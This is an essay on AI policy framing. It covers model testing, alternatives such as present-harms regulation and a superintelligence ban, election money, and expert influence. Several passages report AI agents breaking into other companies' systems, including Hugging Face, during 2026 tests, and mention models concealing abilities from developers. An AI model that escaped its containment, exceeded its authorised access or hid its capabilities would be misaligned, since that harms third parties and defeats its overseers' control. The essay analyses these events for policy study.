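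Model testing therefore has the support of what Maarten Hajer calls a discourse coalition. Safety researchers want it because they fear losing control of AI, the NSA wants to know about cyberattacks, and companies may prefer it to licensing. This makes testing harder to abandon than the framing first used to justify it. But its supporters can disagree about what to test for, and whoever is in charge decides. A benchmark for cyberattacks, for example, would not show whether a model conceals its abilities from its developers.

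CAISSI, the body best placed to investigate that question publicly, has been losing its independence. The Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A month later, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described how officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so outside specialists can no longer check much of what it finds.

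## Which alternatives lost ground, and why

A government that concentrates on testing frontier models has less time and money for other AI proposals. Some of those proposals may deserve to lose, so a proposal's defeat does not by itself show that anyone shut it out. Five alternative government priorities have serious supporters: addressing present harms such as discrimination and surveillance first, limiting the power of AI companies and giving workers a say, halting or banning superintelligence, treating AI as a normal technology, and starting from the needs of poorer countries.

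### Telling exclusion from defeat

People who lose an argument often say that nobody listened. Three questions help to check whether they are right:

1. Did supporters put the position to people who could act on it?
2. Did those people, or the experts they rely on, answer it with reasons?
3. Did supporters have seats on official bodies, money, and citations from other experts?

A position lost on its merits if it got a reasoned answer, even a weak one, and was marginalised if it reached decision-makers and got no answer. Officials can easily ignore people who have no seats, money or citations, which helps to explain why some positions got no answer. But if well-placed supporters got no answer either, the proposal may have been impractical.

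Homeopathy is a fair example of an alternative that was defeated. In 2010 a committee of British MPs took evidence from its supporters, reviewed the research and concluded that the health service should stop paying for it. Homeopaths may still feel excluded, but the committee heard their case and answered it. The same position can do well with one government and badly with another, so its fate needs to be assessed separately in Brussels, London and Washington.

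### Putting present harms first

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made the case for focusing on present harms in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the calculations behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If everybody who might ever live is counted, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today, so discrimination can never take priority. They also object that the probabilities are only researchers' opinions, because there are no past cases of superintelligence on which to base them. Finally, they argue that rights should not be traded away whenever the expected benefit elsewhere is large enough.

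They also describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe. Violations of rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with a threat to everyone. They think longtermists neglect this route because it is hard to model.

Their objection applies to longtermism but not to everyone who fears extinction. The argument from expected deaths counts only people alive now, so it depends on the probability of extinction but not on any view about future generations. Loi and colleagues also say that longtermist ethics suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten their profits. That claim is hard to reconcile with the campaign to ban superintelligence, which several of those companies hope to build.

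The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) shows what a law based on this position might contain. The committee, made up of British MPs and peers, wants to prohibit some uses of AI, possibly including subliminal techniques and some kinds of profiling. Developers of other high-risk systems would need approval first. People would have a right to know when AI played a part in a decision about them and a way to challenge that decision. A single independent regulator would enforce the rules.

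So the position has reached decision-makers, and some hold it. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence six days before the report came out. Sobel evidently doesn't think Parliament has to choose between the two.

Supporters have also answered critics with reasons rather than dismissing them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply, argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That argument doesn't settle how much money each risk should get.

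### Two research literatures

Research on AI ethics, which includes most work on present harms, developed largely apart from research on AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations among the remaining 4,564 researchers were between people in the same field.

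Most of the concentration in contact between the camps comes from the habits of AI researchers in general, a few of whom write papers with a great many others. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. The camps are also more mixed than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both.

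Safety research had not displaced ethics research at the conferences either. The study classed 2,959 papers as purely about ethics and 2,874 as purely about safety.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. It covers 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and institutes. One of the two researchers sorted every title and abstract into categories of risk and remedy. Ethics papers dealt with injustice, facial recognition and the difficulty of appealing against an automated decision, while safety papers dealt with catastrophic risks, attacks on models, and systems that pursue the wrong goal. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect in its design, but safety researchers almost never do.

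Safety and ethics researchers, however, both worry about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Over the years, safety papers have also come to be worded more like ethics papers. Safety researchers may be taking up their critics' concerns or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, more people may be writing with AI, which makes their prose more alike.

Neither study shows which camp governments listen to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave out funding and lobbying, though they suspect that these may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges. Each camp has an international document that reflects its priorities. Roytburg and Miller complain that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias, but the one they cite, the International AI Safety Report, has a section on bias, and its authors include Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had compared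 the two camps' resources. Roytburg and Miller also point out that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which governments adopted in 2021, doesn't deal with long-term catastrophe.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of the catastrophic framing often say that it distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

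In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

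Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. One result from the second experiment pointed towards distraction: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

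This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another, at least over the few minutes it takes to answer a survey. But a committee's time is limited, and if it holds six hearings on biological weapons, it has six fewer for software that screens tenants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. One could investigate this by comparing how a legislature divided its hearings and budgets before and after the Bletchley summit.

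Governments would probably have adopted the present-harms framing if public opinion had decided the matter. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

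### Laws on present harms

Most of the EU AI Act addresses present harms, which is strong evidence against the claim that governments ignore them. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases from scraped online images, and using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. Its longest chapter sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The rules for general-purpose models, which include a compute threshold, were a late addition.

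The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced another ban, which took effect on 2 December. Nudification apps generate nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Earlier in the year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The victims and the harm were obvious, so supporters of a ban hardly needed a think-tank to explain the problem. Enforcement may be harder, since The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for it.

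The amendment that added the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. The Commission justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and the cost to business, not greater dangers elsewhere. European companies that wanted fewer rules did more to delay these duties than fear of extinction did, so the delay does not prove that present harms come second.

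American legislators have acted on present harms too, with laws on intimate images and companion chatbots. The focus on present harms has done worst with the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. In that part of Washington, research on bias has been marginalised without being answered, though it plainly has not been marginalised in Brussels. Britain falls somewhere in between, because its AI Security Institute has dropped bias as a topic while a parliamentary committee wants a law on it.

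### Limiting companies' power

Other critics, including AI Now, think that rules against particular harms don't address the cause. They argue that if a few companies own the chips, the data centres and the best models, banning one harmful use leaves those companies free to cause other harms. These critics want governments to block mergers and exclusive investments, stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, make developers pay for the damage their products do, and let employees bargain over how their employers use AI.

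For a while, advocates of these alternatives held positions in government. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to January 2025, hired advisers from AI Now. In 2024 the commission opened an inquiry into the billions that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry led to a staff report but no order to undo the deals.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, uses international political economy, the study of how states and markets affect each other, to explain why governments hold back from restraining powerful companies. States often gain more by relying on these companies. Reis cites the argument that the United States could have worked with other countries to regulate the internet, but preferred to exploit the surveillance power that its near-monopoly on information flows gave it. A government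 that believes it is racing China has a similar reason not to weaken its own AI companies.

Reis understands geopolitics as critical geopolitics does, but applies this understanding to the researchers and engineers who build AI, not to think-tanks. These employees have some power because companies compete to hire them. In 2018, for instance, protests by Google staff led the company to back out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Reis suggests working with these employees to design tools to help them reflect on the political effects of their work and act together.

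That would do little for call-centre staff whose employer is about to buy a chatbot, or for people who label data or moderate content, whom Reis explicitly leaves out. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, but they won them from the studios, after a strike of nearly five months.

Opponents of limits on companies usually reply that weakening American companies would help China. This would be a proper answer if they showed that several smaller companies would make slower progress than a few giants, but they mostly assume it. The reply also depends on the race framing and doesn't address the complaint that concentrated power is bad for people at home. Limits on companies are therefore a better example of a position marginalised by a dominant framing than present harms are. Ordinary lobbying has also helped defeat these limits, and it is difficult to say whether the lobbying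 or the framing mattered more.

### Banning superintelligence

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and that a mistake might be impossible to undo. They conclude that companies should not build such a system until somebody knows how to control it. MIRI's call for an "off switch" is part of this position, and by September 2026 it had reached legislators in two countries.

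*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

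The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably do that. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the bill would not pause all AI. Companies would still want to know which of their products it covered.

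In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting Sobel's bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and the campaign group ControlAI published the letter (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed books risks being sued by the copyright owners, but the law does not prohibit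 developing the model. Developers can also buy licences, and countries can build data centres. Narayan gave a reason not to legislate, but did not say whether superintelligence should be legal if someone found a way to build it in Britain.

Advocates of a halt complain about their allies as well as governments. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, wrote in 2023 that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public advocacy for one because it could jeopardise their influence with AI companies. If she is right, the funders who gave AI safety its place in Washington also decided which version of it officials would hear. This is only her side, and a funder might reasonably have thought that protests would fail, but a lack of funding does not show that the proposal was wrong.

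A milder example came when Sanders and Casar published their bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse the ban. He said that "a more measured approach is necessary", though Roll Call quotes no specific objection from him.

Experts have raised several objections to stopping the development of advanced AI. A country that stopped alone might lose its lead, inspectors might miss a secret project, and legislators would have to define something that does not yet exist. Supporters have answered with proposals for treaties and for monitoring chips, and specialists now debate the question seriously. Politicians used to be more dismissive. In March 2023, when a reporter asked the White House press secretary about a prediction that advanced AI would kill everyone, people in the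 briefing room laughed. Three and a half years later, a senator was proposing prison sentences for building it. A ban still lacks the votes to become law, but the idea has gained more ground than any of the other four alternatives.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI is important. It separates three things that people often run together: better models, products built with them, and the use of those products throughout the economy. Widespread use comes slowly because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. If AI spreads at a similar speed, governments will have time to see problems and correct them.

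Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little harm without access to money, machines or networks, and people can limit that access with audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security. They worry that keeping powerful models in a few hands would create single points of failure. They want governments to focus on resilience instead, by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying for research on how people use AI.

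This view's central claim is about how quickly people put models to use, so rapid progress in what models can do does not refute it. The 2026 cases in which models broke into real companies' systems during tests are harder to reconcile with it, because they show that capable developers can fail at ordinary security. But the companies found and disclosed the break-ins, and nobody reported a catastrophe, which is roughly what a believer in resilience would expect.

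Of the five positions, this one is the least marginalised. Both men helped write the International AI Safety Report, according to the reference list in Roytburg and Miller. Safety researchers answered their essay in detail and make several of the same recommendations, above all incident reporting. Trump's advisers have expressed similar doubts about imminent AGI. But politicians, including those in the White House, may adopt the two men's scepticism about AGI without adopting the policies they recommend, such as protections for whistleblowers.

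### The priorities of poorer countries

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the focus on present harms nor the focus on extinction captures what AI could do to the global South. Kenya, for example, suffered from organised misinformation before large language models existed, and the paper predicts that the effects of AI-driven manipulation will be much more serious in such countries. It also argues that rich countries' fear of extinction encourages investment in the digital economy while other people are harmed. In Kenya those people included workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could teach its models to avoid such content.

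Governments that took this position seriously would help poorer countries get computing power, train specialists and build models that work in their languages. They would set minimum standards for data workers abroad and give these countries a vote on international rules.

Poorer countries have said much of this at the United Nations, where they have most of the votes. In 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on helping them to develop AI, and governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promises cooperation on this. India hosted the AI summit of February 2026. But the decisions that affect these countries most are usually made elsewhere. A UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have limited, without giving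 them a vote, how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents the definition of AI risk as itself a contest. On this account, the United States talks about existential risk from frontier models, which makes its own companies indispensable to any solution. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a global public good, and so challenges the West's dominance. The commentary first appeared in the state-owned *China Daily* and treats China's motives more kindly than the others'. Even so, it is telling that it lists only three great powers among those defining AI risk.

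This is the clearest case of marginalisation by the three questions. The countries have stated their position in public, officials in Washington have seldom answered it, and its supporters have little money and few widely cited experts. A better description of the problem would be of limited help, because the countries also lack chips and large AI companies and so have little to bargain with. They also don't all want the same things. A government that hopes to attract data centres may see strict rules as a threat to investment, while campaigners in the same country want protection for the people who would work in the centres or live near them.

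## Whether experts shape policy or follow it

Even in rich countries, experts may influence policy less than their reports and fellowships suggest. Officials could have wanted a measure for other reasons and adopted the experts' wording. There are at least four rival explanations of AI policy, and each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
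| Experts shape policy | Officials adopt descriptions and remedies that experts published earlier, including some that nobody else was asking for |
| Company money | Policy follows the biggest spenders |
| Public opinion | Policy changes after voters' views do, on the subjects voters care about |
| Events | Policy changes soon after a shock, whoever is advising the government |
| State interests | A government that changes its aims also changes its advisers, and ignores experts who disagree |

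### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues strongly that company money shapes AI policy. The center, which campaigns for limits on political spending, calculates that AI developers and a few leading figures gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. It argues that the industry's earlier gifts to Donald Trump's incoming administration had already brought "returns" in influence over policy. Trump's later order of December 2025 fits this argument well. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it had lost when the Senate rejected a ban on such laws. But Trump's advisers disliked those laws anyway, and the $180 million includes money from Anthropic, which wants more regulation.

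AI money went to both sides of the election, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. As Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the network Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its main opponent, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

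By 6 November the industry side had spent $27.9 million and its opponents $44.4 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026). The opponents' total includes groups that received money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who object more to the companies' power than to the risk of catastrophe. Stan cites another tracker that puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million. None of these figures includes lobbying.

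Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, so a candidate's party predicted the result much better than AI money did. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

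But these elections are a poor test of what money can do. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. A donation in a safe seat can't change who wins, but it may make the winner more willing to listen to the donor. Money can also frighten candidates into silence, and nobody can count the bills legislators chose not to introduce. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), one safety donor says this fear was why he started giving. Leading the Future doesn't seem to have enforced a strict line consistently, though. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

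Money and expertise are also hard to separate. Curi names AI researchers among the donors to the safety side. A staff revolt at OpenAI helped persuade its president, Greg Brockman, to cancel a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation.

### What voters wanted

Most Americans wanted more AI regulation well before the election. Navigator Research, a left-leaning polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% were in favour in October, up from 60% the previous December. The share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose far more, from 7% to 21%, mostly after August.

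Similarly, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. So the direction of public opinion can't explain why the White House was more interested in safety controls in the autumn than in the spring, although the issue's new importance might.

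Policy has also lagged far behind public opinion. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but Congress had not required this by early December. Politicians may have felt little pressure because the public saw neither party as stronger on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

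Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November. Estimates of how much AI contributed depend on how pollsters asked. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. These findings can both be right, since someone who votes mainly on prices may also care a good deal about a nearby data centre.

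Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had records favouring rapid adoption of AI. This means little without the comparable figure for Republicans who kept their seats. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and many of those who lost would probably have done so whatever their records on AI.

The results on data centres are clearer, with voters siding against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This counts against the view that experts set the agenda, because local data centres matter little to people who worry about a race with China or about losing control of AI. Residents had made data centres a national issue without much help from Washington's think-tanks.

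Experts probably had more influence on the public's fear of catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, although more worried about humans misusing AI (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). In the webinar Mills describes, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that warnings from AI executives had reinforced people's anxieties. Voters also want experts involved. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 21% AI companies.

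### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The White House at first said only that it was monitoring the incident, according to Revell's (2026) *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. By then House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's (2026) *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

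Less than two weeks later, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and lawmakers were calling its strategy ad hoc, as Tucker (2026) describes in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret*. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that in October two senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, urged the administration to adopt federal safety standards and independent testing. The companies' agreement on audits and the planned system for reporting incidents also came that autumn.

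The timing suggests that the break-ins had more effect in a few months than years of papers. Hashim and Irwin, who write for a publication that AI safety donors fund, think the incidents and the reaction to them made Leading the Future's positions untenable. But the break-ins can't explain everything, since Trump had already signed his order on voluntary model testing in June.

They did not dictate a remedy either. Safety researchers had already recommended independent audits, incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s. He found that specialists discuss proposals for years until a crisis or an election gives somebody a chance to attach one to a problem politicians want to solve. On his account, experts have more influence over what a government does than over when it acts.

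Individual motives are harder to establish. Rounds employed a fellow from the Horizon Institute in 2023. He may have signed the October letter because of the break-ins, what he had learned from his staff, or both.

The event was also open to interpretation. Anthropic said that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet while they believed they were in a simulation, but it also judged that the models had behaved recklessly. An official who focuses on the misconfiguration will probably ask for better computer security, while one who focuses on the recklessness may want a kill switch. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the liberal Brennan Center, Toh (2026) recommended that Congress look for systemic failures with a view to regulation. By December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained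 that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Critical geopolitics would lead us to expect disagreement over what an event means, although here the two sides divided more by party than by which experts they had read.

### Governments that choose their experts

The change of president in 2025 comes close to a natural experiment, because the people studying frontier AI stayed mostly the same and hadn't changed their minds. The International AI Safety Report summed up their evidence nine days after Trump took office. Within two weeks of its publication, JD Vance was playing down safety at the Paris summit.

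This counts heavily against the idea that experts control policy. The new administration also found experts who suited it better. Dean Ball, who had worked at the free-market Mercatus Center, joined the White House in 2025 and helped write the AI Action Plan. By September 2026 officials were attacking effective altruists. Forlini suggests one reason was their fear that slower AI development could bring down a stock market that had risen on AI shares.

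Explaining policy by state interests also has a weakness. The United States had the same rival, the same companies and much the same economy under Biden and Trump, yet Biden's officials thought limiting chip sales to most of the world served the national interest, while Trump's thought making those sales did. If "state interest" means whatever the president currently wants, it can explain any policy. Haas is still right that uncertain governments ask experts where their interests lie. Governments can choose which experts to ask, but they may still learn something they didn't expect.

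### Four strategies, and three newer ones

Comparing countries might show whether their policies differ because their experts do or because their interests do. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany in *Talking AI into Being* (2022). These strategies came out before ChatGPT, so the study is now mostly useful as history. All four governments told nearly the same story, in which AI was inevitable and would transform society, other countries were competing for it, and national leaders therefore had to act. But they promised different futures. China's leaders wanted AI to help govern society and restore national greatness, and the first Trump administration wanted to clear obstacles for American business. France offered a more humane alternative to both, and Germany hoped to help its manufacturers.

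The governments' economic and political interests differed so much that shared interests are unlikely to explain the shared story. Governments read one another's strategies, and many hear from the same researchers and consultants, so the story may have spread through experts. National interests explain the different futures better.

Newer policies show much the same pattern. China's AI+ Initiative of 2025 aims to have AI agents and devices in use across 90% of the relevant parts of the economy and society by 2030, and the country's chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". A one-party state that wants growth would probably want both without expert advice. But a Chinese framework on AI safety published a month after the initiative also covers loss of control over AI, a concern that leading Chinese computer scientists have raised in joint statements with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

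European officials used to talk mainly about trustworthy AI and fundamental rights. They now talk at least as much about competitiveness, especially since Mario Draghi, an economist and former head of the European Central Bank, warned in 2024 that the continent was falling behind. His framing may have replaced that of the ethicists, in which case one kind of expert took over from another. But the European Commission may also have asked an economist for a report because it was already worried about growth.

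India presents AI as a tool for development and made "impact" the theme of the AI summit it hosted in February 2026. Its governance guidelines of November 2025 favour "innovation over restraint" and recommend against a separate AI law for now. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, chaired the committee that drafted them. His role shows that academics in that field do not always call for new laws.

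The best comparison is between two positions that France and Germany took in November 2023. On 1 November, they signed the Bletchley declaration on the dangers of frontier models. Later that month, they joined Italy in opposing binding rules for such models in the EU AI Act and asked for codes of conduct instead. Their experts can't have changed much in three weeks. But the declaration imposed no obligations, whereas the rules would have applied to Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American ones. Interests seem to explain more of the variation in governments' positions when rules would burden companies, though Mistral also had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, making its case.

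### Whether the experts were simply right

Officials may have listened to experts because the experts were right, a possibility this comparison has so far left out. Safety researchers had warned for years that capable models might pursue a task in ways their developers didn't intend, and in July 2026 some did. When experts' warnings come true, we don't usually need a theory of hegemony to explain why officials take their advice.

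The sociologist David Bloor argued in the 1970s that true and false beliefs need the same kinds of explanation, because people at the time can't look up which are which. On this view, a warning's accuracy doesn't explain why officials accepted it in one year and ignored it in another. This helps explain early 2025, when the White House set the International AI Safety Report aside. It is less convincing for the period after the break-ins, when new evidence fitted the warnings and officials changed course. Accuracy did matter then, but only after an event that people outside the field could see for themselves.

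The researchers were also right about something fairly specific. The break-ins show that leading developers could not reliably contain their models during tests, but they don't show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Experts who are right about one thing often get more credit for their other opinions, and framing becomes useful again in explaining this.

### Objections to the theory

Critical geopolitics can also fit opposite outcomes equally well, in which case it explains neither. A follower of Laclau and Mouffe could account for safety experts' loss of influence in 2025 by saying that every hegemony is precarious, and for the return of their proposals in 2026 by saying that the framing had been dominant all along.

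Defenders reply that they are asking a different question. In 1993 the political scientist Roxanne Doty distinguished explaining why a government chose a policy from explaining how that choice became possible. A critical geographer might ask how American officials came to see the sale of a computer chip as a threat to national security, without claiming to explain why they acted in October 2022. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't cover the claim that think-tanks turned a policy into common sense. That claim is causal, so it requires evidence about drafts, meetings and alternatives, as well as a good reading of the texts.

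In *Reconsidering the concept of discourse for the field of critical geopolitics*, Martin Müller (2007) finds an inconsistency closer to the centre of the theory. He argues that scholars in the field often describe politicians and strategists as picking whichever discourse suits their aims. His example is Ó Tuathail's study of the first Bush administration, which presents officials as deliberately keeping Cold War language alive. Yet the same scholars take much of their theory from Michel Foucault, who thought that discourses produce the people who speak through them. In a later chapter, Müller adds that they mostly ignore Roland Barthes' "death of the author", the idea that writers can't control what their texts mean.

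Ó Tuathail answers, in a passage Müller quotes, that people are not free to use discourses however they like, because a discourse limits what they can say as well as making it possible. Müller accepts that one can coherently study people who use language for their own purposes under such limits, but he doesn't think one can do so while also claiming Foucault's view of the subject. He proposes following Laclau and Mouffe and studying practices along with language.

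AI policy gives Müller some support, since Trump's government adopted Bostrom's word "superintelligence" but not the warning he attached to it. Experts seem quite good at supplying words but much worse at determining how politicians use them.

Critical geographers are academics who write about world politics, so their own work is also formal geopolitics by their own definition. Feminist critics complain that critical geographers nevertheless tend to write as if they had no particular viewpoint, and Muller concludes that their accounts are "no more and no less valid" than those they criticise. Critical geographers also have a professional reason to believe that intellectuals influence foreign policy, because that influence is one reason to pay geographers.

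The usual reply is that scholars should say where they stand, as Toal does when he places the school's founders left of centre. Readers can then allow for bias, but they still don't know how much to allow for. Muller's conclusion goes too far if it means that no account is better supported than another. Kuus's interviews in Brussels are better evidence of how officials come to trust an expert than a close reading of one telegram is, whatever the researchers' politics.

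### What would count against the experts' influence

Government records from the summer and autumn of 2026 could show where the plans for audits and incident reporting came from. If company lawyers or security officials developed the plans without using safety researchers' earlier proposals, the similarity between the plans and the proposals would be mostly a coincidence, and Kingdon's explanation would also fail.

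Fellowships offer another way to check whether experts shape policy, because some congressional offices that ask for a Horizon fellow get one and others don't. If the two groups went on to sponsor similar bills and describe AI in similar ways, placing experts in government would not have made much difference. Researchers would need to compare offices that were about equally interested in AI to begin with, which is hard with so few fellows.

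The July break-ins also allow a wider comparison, because every government learned of them at about the same time. Some governments have AI safety institutes and close ties to think-tanks, and others have neither. If the governments with neither described the incidents in the same way and adopted the same remedies just as quickly, the events themselves would explain the policies better than the experts' influence would.
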